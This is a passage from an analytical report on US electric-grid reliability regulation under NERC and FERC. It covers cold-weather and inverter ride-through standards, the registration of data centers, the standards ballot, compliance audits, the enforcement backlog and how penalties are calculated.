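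### Cold weather

In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants in Texas and elsewhere in the Southwest, and operators had to cut off power to customers. NERC began work on a cold-weather standard, but in 2013 one of its committees ranked extreme weather a "low priority". The committee concluded that the 2011 event had only isolated effects and that NERC's voluntary guidelines dealt with the problem. NERC then ended the project, a decision First and Faugust call perhaps one of its "most regrettable missteps".

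NERC offered guidelines and training seminars instead. After another damaging cold spell in 2014, it again relied on voluntary measures. But a later report found that as of 2019, a third of the generator owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter.

NERC restarted the standards project after a third cold-weather event, in 2018, and had not finished when a much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021. Grid operators had to make the largest controlled power cut in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June, and FERC approved them in August without asking for changes. The standards require plant owners to have a cold-weather plan that includes freeze protection, annual inspections and training. They became enforceable on April 1, 2023, a little over 12 years after the 2011 outages.

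NERC's next set of standards went further and required owners to correct equipment that could not withstand specified temperatures. FERC approved them in 2023 but found serious gaps. Owners could exempt themselves by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint. They had 60 months to protect existing plants and no deadline for finishing repairs under their corrective plans. FERC gave NERC twelve months to write objective criteria for exemptions, name an authority to review them, and shorten the timetable.

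Some plant owners wanted a guaranteed way to recover their costs before the rules took effect. FERC replied that cost recovery was outside the scope of a reliability case and that owners could seek it elsewhere. Others argued that Section 215, which bars standards from requiring new generating capacity, also bars them from requiring owners to install equipment at existing plants. FERC rejected this argument because protecting a plant from freezing does not add to its capacity.

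FERC approved a revised standard in June 2024 but again ordered improvements. In January 2025 NERC's board invoked Section 321 to finish the next version, which FERC approved in September 2025. Repairing the 2023 standard had taken more than two and a half years. An agency with the SEC's power to delete parts of a self-regulator's rules could have removed the self-declared exemption at the start, though it would still have needed engineers to work out a replacement.

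In 2023, FERC ordered a separate standard requiring companies to consider extreme weather when they plan the transmission system. It gave NERC 18 months to develop the standard and approved it in February 2025.

### Solar, wind and battery plants

Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert direct current to alternating current. When a short circuit on a transmission line briefly disturbs the voltage, the controls on these plants may disconnect them or momentarily stop their output. A plant that keeps running "rides through" the disturbance. If many plants fail to do so at once, the grid can lose a large amount of generation because of an ordinary short circuit that it would otherwise withstand.

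The problem became widely known after a wildfire in southern California in August 2016, when faults on transmission lines caused solar plants to cut their output by about 1,200 megawatts. At least a dozen later NERC reports documented similar failures. In October 2023 FERC, citing NERC's slow progress, issued Order No. 901, which contained more than sixty directives and set deadlines in 2024, 2025 and 2026. FERC had also ordered NERC to register the owners of smaller plants that together matter to the grid, because many of these owners had not been bound by the standards.

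The ride-through standard was due in November 2024, and it failed several ballots that year. Voters mainly disagreed about how wide an exception to give existing plants whose hardware could not meet the requirement without prohibitively expensive changes. With the deadline close, NERC's board used its Section 321 power for the first time and called a technical conference, which met in September 2024. The drafting team used what it learned there to revise the exception, and the new draft passed. NERC filed it on time, so the board did not have to impose its own text.

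FERC approved the standard in Order No. 909 in July 2025, and owners had about a year before the first requirements applied. The rule became enforceable roughly ten years after the wildfire.

Work on related standards continued into 2026. A standard for checking the computer models that planners use for power plants passed with 83.3 percent approval, and NERC filed it in November 2025, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Another standard requires companies to report sudden losses of inverter-based generation. NERC recommended action on such losses in a November 2020 report. The first draft of the reporting rule won 32 percent approval in 2023, the second won 91 percent in January 2026, and the rule was on the board's agenda that June. In the five and a half years after its 2020 report, NERC relied on companies to report these losses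 voluntarily.

### Where the time went

| Hazard | Widely known | FERC ordered or approved a standard | Enforceable | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants freezing | February 2011 | Approved August 2021 | April 2023 | 12 years, 2 months |
| Inverter-based plants cutting out | August 2016 | Ordered October 2023, approved July 2025 | About October 2026 | About 10 years |
| Data centers disconnecting suddenly | 2022 | Ordered July 2026 | Awaiting FERC's approval | Over 4 years so far |

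The ballot accounts for little of the delay in the first two cases. NERC lost most of the time on cold weather because it dropped the project in 2013 and did not resume it until after the 2018 event. On inverters, seven years passed before FERC issued its order, and the drafting, failed ballots and conference then took about 13 months. FERC shares the responsibility because it could have ordered a standard on either subject much earlier. The ballot may have had an indirect effect if NERC's staff avoided projects they expected voters to reject, but the record does not show whether they did.

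The data-center case suggests how fast the process can go once FERC orders a standard. Since 2022 NERC has analyzed numerous events in which data centers and similar sites unexpectedly disconnected from the grid, leaving operators with a sudden surplus of power. It issued formal alerts in September 2025 and May 2026. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By mid-October the drafts had passed their final ballot. They would cover computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The submission came four months after the order, compared with 13 months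 for the ride-through standard, though NERC had already spent several years studying the data-center problem.

### The case for a slow process, and the plan to speed it up

The industry defends the process by arguing that the people who run the equipment know what will work. The ride-through dispute partly supports this, because the voters had identified a real problem with older plants and the standard passed once the team had dealt with it. A rule that many plants physically could not meet would have led to many violations or exemption requests without making the grid more stable. In the survey for NERC's white paper, many respondents wanted to keep the two-thirds threshold to guard against poorly supported standards, and they considered repeated rounds of comment essential for getting the details right.

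But the same survey and NERC's own data point to serious weaknesses. Commenters often read a draft mainly to see whether they might violate it, and drafts repeatedly fail for that reason. NERC has proposed suspending enforcement of some new standards to ease this worry. The task force described the cycle of drafts and comments as "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". It also found that some people vote no because they have not read the draft.

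The pool of voters also shrank by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, and four of its ten segments have never had enough members to reach their full voting weight. The two segments for electricity users are chronically short of members, so those users have less say than the formula intends. Some critics consider the ballot itself a form of regulatory capture.

The 2023 changes were meant to speed up the process. They shortened some comment periods, allowed teams to skip the final ballot when support was high, and ended the requirement that NERC keep its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, which sets general rules for writing standards by consensus. In 2025 NERC told FERC that the changes had produced "only a modest effect".

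By then, NERC's board had set up the task force to look for larger changes. The white paper's options included using AI to write first drafts and replacing the ballot pools with a standing body of 22 representatives, two from each of 11 sectors. The most radical option would have abolished the ballot. NERC would have published a draft, taken public comments and revised it, much as a federal agency does.

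The recommendations that NERC's board accepted in February 2026 keep a ballot but streamline it. Under them, NERC would also choose priorities twice a year, draw on pools of industry experts, and give urgent projects a faster route, according to Mitchell (2026), in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. NERC plans to abolish the Standards Committee and have a different group oversee new projects. It intends to put the rule changes to its board in spring 2027, more than two years after it set up the task force, and FERC will then have to approve them.

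## How compliance is monitored and audited

Section 215 applies to all "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage grid, but Congress did not define "user", and FERC declined to do so in 2006 and again in 2007. In practice, a company learns that it must comply when NERC puts it on a public register. The Regional Entities then monitor the registered companies, relying heavily on evidence and reports the companies supply.

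### Who has to register

NERC registers companies by function and, for some functions, by size. The functions include transmission owner, generator operator and balancing authority (a company that keeps supply and demand equal in its area). One company can have several functions. Each standard lists the functions it applies to, so a company can look up its duties.

An ordinary power plant qualifies for registration if it connects at 100 kilovolts or more and has either one generating unit above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly the same as megawatts) or a total capacity above 75 MVA. NERC can also register a smaller company it considers "material" to reliability.

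When the program began, NERC invited companies to register, and the Regional Entities wrote to those that had not. A company that disagrees with its registration can appeal within NERC and then to FERC. First and Faugust count about 35 appeals since 2007, of which about ten reached FERC, almost all of them by 2013. That is a small number, since the register usually held 1,200 to 1,400 companies.

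Early on, the boundary depended partly on the region. NERC's definition of the grid generally covered equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, but each Regional Entity could adapt it, and four did. In June 2007, the month the standards became enforceable, lightning struck at or near a substation in Queens, New York. Six 138-kilovolt lines and five generators went out of service, and 137,000 customers lost power. The Regional Entity for New York and New England had allowed the lines' owner to class them as local distribution, which Section 215 exempts.

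In 2010 FERC ordered NERC to fix this and suggested ending the regional discretion. The definition FERC approved in 2012 keeps the 100-kilovolt threshold, adds lists of inclusions and exclusions, and lets an owner apply for an exemption. New York State argued in court that the threshold covered local lines that Congress had exempted. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015 because the threshold was only a starting point that owners could contest.

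NERC had prepared for many exemption requests, but by July 2017 it had approved only six exclusions. It had also approved 36 requests to include equipment. A simple threshold, with a way to contest it, gave the industry about a decade of stability.

### Solar, wind and battery plants

The disturbances after 2016 showed that many small solar plants can cut out at the same moment. The size limits did not account for this because they were based on the assumption that a small plant could do little harm. Twenty solar farms of 40 MVA each have as much capacity as a large power station, yet under the general rule none of them had to register. NERC could register "material" companies, but this did not help much because the power applied to companies individually and there was little precedent for adding up the effects of several.

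In 2022 FERC told NERC to find and register the owners and operators of inverter-based plants that together affect grid reliability, whatever their individual size. The few commenters who objected mainly questioned whether the facts supported treating the plants as a group. FERC cited NERC's reports on disturbances involving these plants and how quickly their number was growing. It also wanted regions with few such plants to prepare before they had many.

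FERC left the registration thresholds to NERC, which proposed to register plants that total at least 20 MVA and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. FERC approved the thresholds in 2024. NERC estimated that they would cover about 97.5 percent of the inverter-based plants connected to the high-voltage grid. They do not cover plants on local distribution systems. By spring 2025 the register had grown to more than 1,800 entries.

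### Data centers

NERC is now extending the same reasoning to companies that use electricity. FERC anticipated the problem in 2006, when it rejected NERC's proposed definition of "user" because it might leave out a large industrial customer connected directly to the high-voltage grid.

NERC sent its May 2026 alert about data centers to transmission owners, balancing authorities and four other kinds of registered entity. The data centers were not registered as computing loads, so NERC addressed the companies that serve them.

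NERC had already proposed to register data centers, opening a 45-day comment period on April 1, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). The draft criteria, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sets out in *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), would have covered a site that

- contributed to a total connected load of at least 20 megawatts
- connected to the grid at a single point at 60 kilovolts or more
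- hosted at least one megawatt of computing

In slides for a working group of the Texas grid operator, NERC (2026) explained that it was concerned with the combined effect of these sites. It included the one-megawatt minimum to exclude sites with trivial computing, presumably such as a steelworks with a server room. After the comments came in, NERC split the proposed category into a "Computational Load Owner" and a "Computational Load Operator", which it announced in August (NERC, 2026).

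FERC's July 16 order covered registration as well as standards. It relied heavily on NERC's earlier work, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026). FERC (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to file both, and until March 1, 2027, to submit a plan for further work. Troutman Energy Report (2026) points out that NERC had already proposed the December date, so the order mainly made a voluntary timetable binding. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), a note by the law firm Willkie, explains that the order did not itself impose any duties on data centers.

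The draft standards now before FERC have higher thresholds than the April registration draft. Data centers will have no duties under the standards until FERC approves them, but Google, one of the largest data-center owners, already has a representative on NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee. NERC's board appointed the representative in February 2026 to a seat for large electricity customers.

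### How the Regional Entities find violations

The most thorough check is a compliance audit, in which a Regional Entity's staff examine a company's record on a selection of standards. A spot check is narrower and often covers a single requirement. In a self-certification, the Regional Entity asks a company to state whether it has complied with particular requirements. A company that finds its own violation can submit a self-report. The Regional Entity can also open an investigation, for example after a disturbance on the grid.

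NERC's rules require the Regional Entity to audit three kinds of company at least once every three years: reliability coordinators (which watch over a wide area of the grid), balancing authorities and transmission operators. These companies' control rooms run the grid from minute to minute, and there are not many of them.

WECC, the western Regional Entity, had 480 registered entities in the United States in February 2026, according to its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). These included two reliability coordinators, 34 balancing authorities and 51 transmission operators. Even if no company held more than one of these roles, the three-year rule would cover only 87 of the 480, or fewer than one in five.

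For everyone else, the timing and content of an audit depend on risk. The Regional Entity uses an "inherent risk assessment" to estimate how much harm the company could do to the grid, given its characteristics. According to a later edition of WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), WECC sorts companies into high, medium and low risk and uses these categories to set the objectives of each audit, spot check or self-certification. NERC and the Regional Entities also publish an annual plan of the risks they will prioritize. The latest, Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP* (Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Implementation Plan), keeps mostly the same risks as the year before.

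These methods mostly find cybersecurity violations. Five of NERC's security standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The operations and planning standard with the most reported violations accounted for 89.

The number of self-reports is hard to interpret because it depends on many things besides how often companies break the rules. WECC says it is also affected by the strength of companies' internal controls, new versions of standards, and compliance problems shared by related companies. A company that checks itself carefully may therefore report more violations than a careless one.

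FERC can also audit companies itself. During fiscal year 2025, its staff conducted non-public audits of companies' compliance with the cybersecurity standards. Most of the procedures they examined met the requirements, but some possible violations and security risks remained, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports in *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. These audits give FERC some evidence of compliance that does not come through NERC or the Regional Entities.

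### One audit, step by step

Suppose a Regional Entity decides in 2027 to audit the owner of several solar farms. It begins with the company's risk assessment. The farms are in an area with many other inverter-based plants, so the auditors choose the new ride-through standard, among others. They notify the company of the audit and the requirements it will cover.

The company then receives a request for evidence through Align, the software that NERC and the Regional Entities use for compliance work. It acknowledges the request in Align and can ask there for more time, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ReliabilityFirst, one of the Regional Entities.

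To see what might satisfy the auditors, the company can read NERC's worksheet for the standard. The worksheet describes types of evidence a company may use and how auditors may assess them, but it does not require any particular document. The solar company might send its inverters' control settings and recordings of how the inverters behaved during a recent fault. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) reports that NERC issued worksheets for the ride-through standard and four others due to take effect on October 1, 2026.

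The auditors compare this material with the requirement. They may interview the engineers, and on a site visit they can check whether the settings on the equipment match those in the files. If they find that the inverters at one farm would disconnect too early, they record a possible violation, and the Regional Entity's enforcement staff take over. The staff have to establish how much risk the problem posed to the grid and when it began, because penalties can be charged for each day it lasted. They also consider whether several violations point to a wider failure in the company's compliance program.

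The company meanwhile prepares a mitigation plan, a written commitment to fix the problem. Correcting the settings at one farm may not be enough if the same contractor programmed the others. The company certifies the repair once it is complete, and the Regional Entity asks for evidence. Depending on the risk, the case then ends with a penalty or one of the lighter outcomes NERC introduced after its first enforcement system broke down.

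### How equal treatment led to a backlog

At first NERC and the Regional Entities made little distinction between serious violations and trivial ones. They audited every company with a given function on the same standards, whatever its size or possible effect on the grid.

When FERC wrote its rules in 2006, some commenters suggested that companies report only violations with a material effect on reliability, or report less urgent ones quarterly. FERC refused because calling some violations less significant would send the wrong signal, and because the judgment was "ultimately subjective". It had some justification, since nobody yet had much experience judging how dangerous a given violation was. An untrimmed tree, for example, may look like a minor violation but become dangerous when the power line above it sags.

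FERC then added to the workload. Nearly all cases end in settlements, which the 2006 rules required NERC to send to FERC only for information. In April 2008 FERC decided to review settlements as closely as any other penalty. That July, after seeing NERC's first 37 penalties, it asked for fuller records, including how many days each violation lasted, the facts behind each penalty factor, and proof that the company had fixed the problem.

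A minimal-risk violation with no fine could therefore require a settlement agreement, a second document restating its terms, the original self-report or audit report, a formal mitigation plan, and certificates that the work was done and checked. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, and the Regional Entities could not produce these files fast enough. Staff working through old cases had less time for new ones, while companies waited to learn how their cases would be resolved.

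In October 2009 NERC tried to clear part of the backlog with a single filing that covered 564 violations by 140 registered entities. NERC described the violations as older and relatively minor, and 541 of them carried no fine. The other 23, which involved eight companies, carried fines of $1,000 to $15,000, totaling $91,000, or about $161 per violation in the filing. The fines alone could hardly justify so much paperwork, but the process also made companies document their repairs.

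FERC accepted the filing a month later. It had already changed its position that October, when it warned that an excessive backlog could undermine the purposes of Section 215 and told NERC that the record of a case should be proportionate to its importance. In a later order, it compared the lighter treatment to parking and speeding tickets.

### Lighter treatment for minor violations

NERC next shortened the forms, introducing abbreviated notices of penalty and then, in early 2011, an "administrative citation" that reduced each case to a row in a spreadsheet. The citation lasted only until August. NERC could use it only for requirements it had already ranked as lower or medium risk, which excluded many violations that had done little harm.

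In September 2011 NERC introduced a different process for handling violations, called "find, fix, track and report". If a violation had posed minimal risk and the company had repaired it, NERC would list the case in a spreadsheet and seek no penalty. It sent FERC 117 cases to show how this would work.

FERC agreed in March 2012, on condition that NERC publish the cases, verify the repairs, set clear criteria and apply them consistently across regions. In 2013 it extended the track to some moderate-risk violations and to repairs still in progress. But it kept the requirement that a senior officer of the company attest that the problem had been fixed, which NERC had asked to drop.

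The new track saved paperwork, but the average age of cases fell only from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013. FERC said it expected better from an organization that had added enforcement staff. NERC could count the pages and hours the track saved, but FERC found it "difficult to gauge the direct benefit" for reliability.

In November 2014 NERC proposed to organize the whole program around risk. The inherent risk assessments date from this plan, as does the practice of looking at a company's internal controls (its own procedures for preventing and catching mistakes) before deciding how much to audit. The plan also created two new ways of handling minimal-risk violations:

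- A **compliance exception** is a violation that the Regional Entity records, and the company repairs, without a penalty or a formal enforcement action.
- **Self-logging** allows a company with good controls to keep a running list of such violations instead of reporting each one separately. The Regional Entity then presumes that each item on the list is a compliance exception.

FERC accepted the plan in February 2015 with conditions. The Regional Entity had to formally review a company's controls before the company could start self-logging. If the company broke the same or a closely related requirement again, the Regional Entity had to consider whether it should still get a compliance exception. Without that condition, a company might have treated the exceptions as permission to repeat minor mistakes.

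NERC reported that the backlog fell by nearly 50 percent in 2025, according to RTO Insider. A sizable backlog had therefore either persisted or built up again more than fifteen years after the mass filing.

### What FERC refused

FERC let NERC reduce the work on each minor case, but it repeatedly refused to let minor cases out of its sight.

| Decision | What NERC proposed | Why FERC refused |
|---|---|---|
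| 2015 | Keep compliance exceptions out of public view | Publication educates the industry and adds to the oversight of NERC |
| 2017 | Stop publishing self-logged violations | FERC had already rejected the argument that minor cases distract the public |
| 2017 | Allow compliance exceptions for some moderate-risk violations | The response should reflect differences in risk |
| 2022 | Abolish minimum audit intervals for the three main kinds of operator | FERC's rules require "rigorous audits" |
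| 2022 | Replace monthly filings on compliance exceptions with periodic sampling | Much of NERC's enforcement would escape FERC's review |
| 2022 | Stop routine reporting of self-logged violations to FERC | FERC's rules require prompt reports of all violations |

NERC had a reasonable case. It argued in 2014 that publishing trivial violations had no benefit and used up resources needed elsewhere. In 2021 it called the fixed audit schedule "arbitrary", since a well-run control room might need an audit less often than every three years and a troubled one more often. Auditing well-run control rooms more often than necessary leaves auditors less time for troubled ones.

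But scheduling audits by risk alone works only if the Regional Entity has judged the risk correctly. A fixed interval guarantees that auditors will eventually examine an important operator that the Regional Entity has wrongly rated as safe. NERC had also proposed to shorten the time companies must keep evidence, and FERC thought this made the loss of a fixed interval worse. If an audit came late, the records might already be gone.

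Publishing violations similarly lets outsiders look for patterns. They can learn very little from a single minor violation, but hundreds can show whether many companies are struggling with the same requirement, or whether one region excuses what another punishes. However, NERC limits the public record by withholding the names of companies that break cybersecurity rules.

NERC's recent proposals have been more cautious. In November 2024, it told FERC that it would shorten its handling of compliance exceptions but still send FERC every minimal-risk case.

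### Who audits the Regional Entities

Six Regional Entities make the initial judgments about risk, so companies may get different treatment for the same violation in different regions. FERC anticipated this problem in its 2006 rules, which require NERC to audit each Regional Entity's enforcement work and report the results to FERC. The rules also allow procedures to differ by region only for good reason, and custom does not qualify.

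In 2021 FERC found that NERC had failed to complete these audits and that its proposed replacement for them appeared to weaken the structure that the 2006 rules had set up. When NERC misses a deadline, FERC usually responds by issuing another order, whereas a Regional Entity can discipline a company that misses one.

In its orders on lighter enforcement, FERC has repeatedly raised the problem of inconsistency among the regions. In 2012 it doubted that they would apply the find-and-fix track consistently. A year later it noted, from NERC's own account, that the regions' efforts had not been coordinated well enough "to produce consistent results". When it approved the risk-based program, it told NERC to assess the regions' consistency every year. NERC and FERC staff also review a sample of the minor cases annually, which could catch a region that is too lenient.

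In 2024 FERC was still asking for a full set of measures for judging NERC's oversight objectively. NERC (2025) responded with a list of measures, one of which is whether each Regional Entity finishes a company's risk assessment before auditing the company. That measure will reveal a Regional Entity that skips the assessment, but two Regional Entities could both score 100 percent and still rate identical companies differently. To detect that, NERC would have to give the same case to several Regional Entities and compare their ratings.

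## How penalties are set and how large they are

A violation too serious to end as a compliance exception can bring a financial penalty. Section 215 requires only that the penalty "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take into account the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. NERC's sanction guidelines set out how to calculate the amount, and federal law caps it.

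### The ceiling

In its 2006 rules, FERC applied the original ceiling of $1 million per violation per day to NERC's penalties. That ceiling stayed in place until 2016, when an inflation adjustment raised it to $1,193,970, according to Pierce Atwood's *FERC Increases Maximum Civil Penalty Amounts to Adjust for Inflation* (2016). In January 2025, FERC raised it from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648 (FERC, 2025).

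That figure still applied in August 2026, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The annual adjustment depends on the October consumer price index, and there was no index for October 2025 because of a government shutdown. The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts in its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

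Because the ceiling applies to each day, a 30-day violation could in theory cost $47.5 million, and a year-long one could cost $578 million. Many violations last for years, since a wrong setting or an outdated record can go unnoticed until someone checks it. The ceiling therefore rarely limits a penalty in practice, and the amounts depend much more on the guidelines and the judgment of the people who apply them.

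### How a Regional Entity calculates a penalty

The calculation starts with how dangerous it is to violate the requirement. NERC assigns every requirement a "violation risk factor" of high, medium or lower in advance. A requirement is high-risk if violating it could directly cause or contribute to instability, a break-up of the grid or a cascading failure, according to NERC's *Violation Risk Factors*.

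The Regional Entity then considers how far the company fell short, using a "violation severity level" that runs from "lower" to "severe." An owner that inspected 95 percent of its lines and one that inspected none have both broken an inspection requirement, but the second violation has a much higher severity level.

The two ratings together determine a range of dollar amounts. The Regional Entity chooses a base penalty from that range, considering how long the violation lasted and whether the company had committed similar ones before. The penalty can go down if the company reports the violation itself or cooperates, and up if it conceals evidence or obstructs the investigation.

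The credit for cooperation is worth up to 20 percent of the base penalty. ReliabilityFirst's *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022) explains how a company might earn it. When an owner finds one mistake in its equipment records, it may have to check all its similar equipment, which can take six months to several years. A cooperative owner finishes the repairs in a reasonable time or faster, and promptly tells the Regional Entity about any new mistakes. In rare cases, a Regional Entity increases the penalty because a company did not cooperate.

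Suppose a transmission owner has overstated how much power one of its lines can safely carry. The mistake lasted two years, and the owner had committed a similar violation before, but it found and reported this one itself. The amounts and percentages in the table are hypothetical, except for the 20 percent cooperation credit, which is the real maximum.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
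| Starting amount, chosen from the range | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Increase for two years' duration | +$100,000 | $300,000 |
| Similar earlier violation | +10% of $300,000 | $330,000 |
| Self-report | −10% of $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Full cooperation | −20% of $300,000 | $240,000 |

If the owner had altered its records to hide the mistake, it would have lost both credits. With a 30 percent increase for concealment, it would have owed $420,000. The legal maximum for a single two-year violation is about $1.16 billion, nearly 5,000 times the $240,000 in the table.

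Several steps in the calculation depend on judgment. Two Regional Entities could choose different starting amounts from the same range, or disagree about whether a company's cooperation justified a 5 percent or a 20 percent reduction. FERC has ordered NERC to explain more clearly in its guidelines how NERC and the Regional Entities apply the base penalty, the adjustments and nonmonetary sanctions.

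### From settlement to court

After the Regional Entity finds a violation, it usually negotiates a settlement with the company covering the facts, the penalty and the repairs. The company may not have to admit anything. Hamilton Liberty and Essential Power Rock Springs, two companies registered as owners and operators of power plants, neither admitted nor denied the violations in NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2025). In another NERC notice, from the Midwest, the company admitted the violation and accepted the penalty. A company that refuses to settle can ask for a hearing.

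NERC must file a notice of penalty with FERC before a penalty can take effect. The notice includes the violated requirement, the findings of fact, a description of the penalty and the record of the case. FERC then has 30 days to decide whether to review the penalty, and the company can request a review during the same period. If neither acts, the penalty takes effect.

NERC sends these notices in monthly batches. In 2008 FERC said that in deciding whether to look further, it would consider:

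- how serious the violation was
- the risk to the grid and any actual harm
- whether the penalty was consistent with others
- whether it would improve compliance and reliability

FERC staff examine each batch informally, and FERC then announces that it will not review the penalties further. The law does not require this announcement, but First and Faugust write that FERC has consistently made it.

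If FERC does open a review, it examines the evidence afresh rather than simply deferring to NERC. It has examined evidence this way in only one case, in 2015, when it upheld a $52,000 penalty. It has also reviewed a handful of penalties in which the parties disputed the law but not the facts. A company that loses at FERC can take the case to a federal appeals court.

Companies rarely contest NERC's enforcement actions. Of the 1,025 violations NERC publicly listed in its spreadsheet notices of penalty between 2011 and 2020, only 44, or about 4 percent, had no settlement. Even those 44 may not have been disputed, because a company can accept a penalty without signing a settlement. First and Faugust write that the number of contested enforcement actions before NERC "can be counted on two hands".

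Companies may settle because they consider the penalties fair, or because fighting a penalty of this size costs too much. A company facing a $52,000 penalty could easily spend more than that on lawyers, and it will deal with the same Regional Entity again at its next audit. The low number of disputes is therefore weak evidence that the penalties are correct. It also means that FERC and the courts have had few chances to test how NERC sets them.

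### What NERC and the Regional Entities have imposed

The best-known NERC penalty, a $10 million settlement that NERC filed in January 2019, is far larger than most. It covered 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards, an average of about $79,000 per violation. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities.

In a recent large case, Entergy, a utility in the South, agreed to pay $1.25 million (Mann 2025, *FERC Approves $1.25M SERC-Entergy Settlement*). SERC Reliability, the Regional Entity for the Southeast, found that Entergy staff had ignored several high-priority warnings, and that ignoring one of them led to a loss of power for several customers. The penalty is large by NERC's standards but smaller than the maximum for one violation lasting a single day.

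Other penalties from 2025 were smaller still. *FERC Upholds $150K Penalty for Facility Misratings* (Mann, 2025) describes a monthly filing with 22 violations of the standards on equipment ratings. In March, two utilities in ReliabilityFirst's region settled for a combined $420,000 (Mann, *FERC Approves $420K in Penalties for RF Utilities*, 2025). Some settlements involve no money. For example, Texas RE did not fine Luminant, a Texas power company, for violating a regional standard (RTO Insider, *Notice of Penalty (NOP)*).

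These cases suggest that a company can expect to pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a violation serious enough for a fine. But the average across all violations would be far lower, because most minimal-risk violations now end as compliance exceptions, which carry no fine.

### What FERC has imposed itself

FERC can also investigate a violation of a reliability standard and impose its own penalty without waiting for NERC. It adopted separate guidelines for these cases in 2010. FERC bases the penalty largely on the harm or risk of harm, and it also considers the company's efforts to fix the problem, senior managers' involvement, earlier violations, self-reporting and cooperation.

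Most of the largest reliability penalties have come from FERC's investigations of blackouts. The biggest followed an outage in Florida in February 2008, eight months after the standards became enforceable. Florida Power & Light settled for $25 million in October 2009. In March 2010, the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, which was then one of the Regional Entities that enforced the standards, received a $350,000 penalty for breaking them, according to FERC's list of civil penalties.

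In September 2011 an outage spread across parts of Arizona, southern California and northwestern Mexico. FERC reached settlements with several organizations:

| Organization | Main failures | Penalty | Part the organization could spend on improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Did not carry out some planning studies or coordinate them with its neighbors | $3.25 million | $1.25 million |
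| Imperial Irrigation District | Similar planning failures, and did not set valid operating limits | $12 million | $9 million |
| California ISO | Did not monitor a major power path in a way that would warn operators to act | $6 million | $4 million |

The three penalties total $21.25 million, but the organizations could spend $14.25 million of that on making the grid more reliable, leaving about a third to pay as ordinary fines. WECC, which at the time also monitored the western grid as its reliability coordinator, settled for $16 million in 2015.

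When a company can count improvements toward its penalty, money that would have gone to the Treasury can pay for work that might prevent the next outage, such as better monitoring. But the penalty is much weaker if the company would have made the same improvements anyway. FERC tried to prevent this in a 2022 settlement with PacifiCorp, a western utility. PacifiCorp could spend $2.5 million of its $4.4 million penalty on improvements, but they had to go beyond what the standards already required, and FERC's enforcement staff had to approve them.

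That case also shows how far actual penalties can fall below the daily maximum. FERC's staff concluded that from August 2009 to August 2017, PacifiCorp had failed to keep its line ratings consistent with its own method for calculating them. The company neither admitted nor denied this. Its penalty comes to about $1,500 a day over nearly eight years, while the maximum throughout that period was at least $1 million a day.

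FERC has imposed much larger penalties for market fraud. In 2012 Constellation, an energy trading company, agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and give up another $110 million. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million they had received for an energy-efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. FERC could calculate what these companies had gained. It is much harder to say what a utility gained by skipping a planning study, especially if no blackout followed.

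Reliability cases can be a small part of FERC's penalties. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025) lists civil penalties totaling about $14.8 million, and only one of them, for $350,000, concerned NERC's system. That total excludes the penalties that NERC and the Regional Entities imposed that year, including Entergy's.

### Other sanctions, and bodies that cannot be fined

NERC's penalty guidelines must also cover non-monetary sanctions, which can in principle include limits on what a company may do on the grid. But a utility often has no replacement. If NERC stopped the only transmission owner in an area from operating its lines, customers would lose power, which is what the standards are meant to prevent.

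Settlements tend to require repairs, training and extra supervision. FERC has required many companies to submit compliance reports for several years after a settlement. In 2011 it penalized the Grand River Dam Authority, an Oklahoma state agency that produces and sells electricity, over 52 requirements in 19 standards. The authority paid a $350,000 fine and had to spend another $2 million on repairs and better compliance.

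Federal power agencies must follow the standards, but they do not have to pay fines. In *Southwestern Power Administration v. FERC* (2014), a federal appeals court held that Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity from such penalties. NERC can still find that a federal agency broke a standard and require it to fix the problem. Federal agencies that signed the older western contracts, however, had agreed to pay fines.

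This immunity does not extend to state and local bodies. Besides the Grand River Dam Authority, FERC has penalized the Imperial Irrigation District and the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, both publicly owned.

### Whether the fines are large enough to deter

A company that cared only about money would compare what it saves by breaking a rule with the fine it expects to pay. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the owner in the illustration had a 50 percent chance of being caught and would then pay $240,000, the expected fine would be $120,000.

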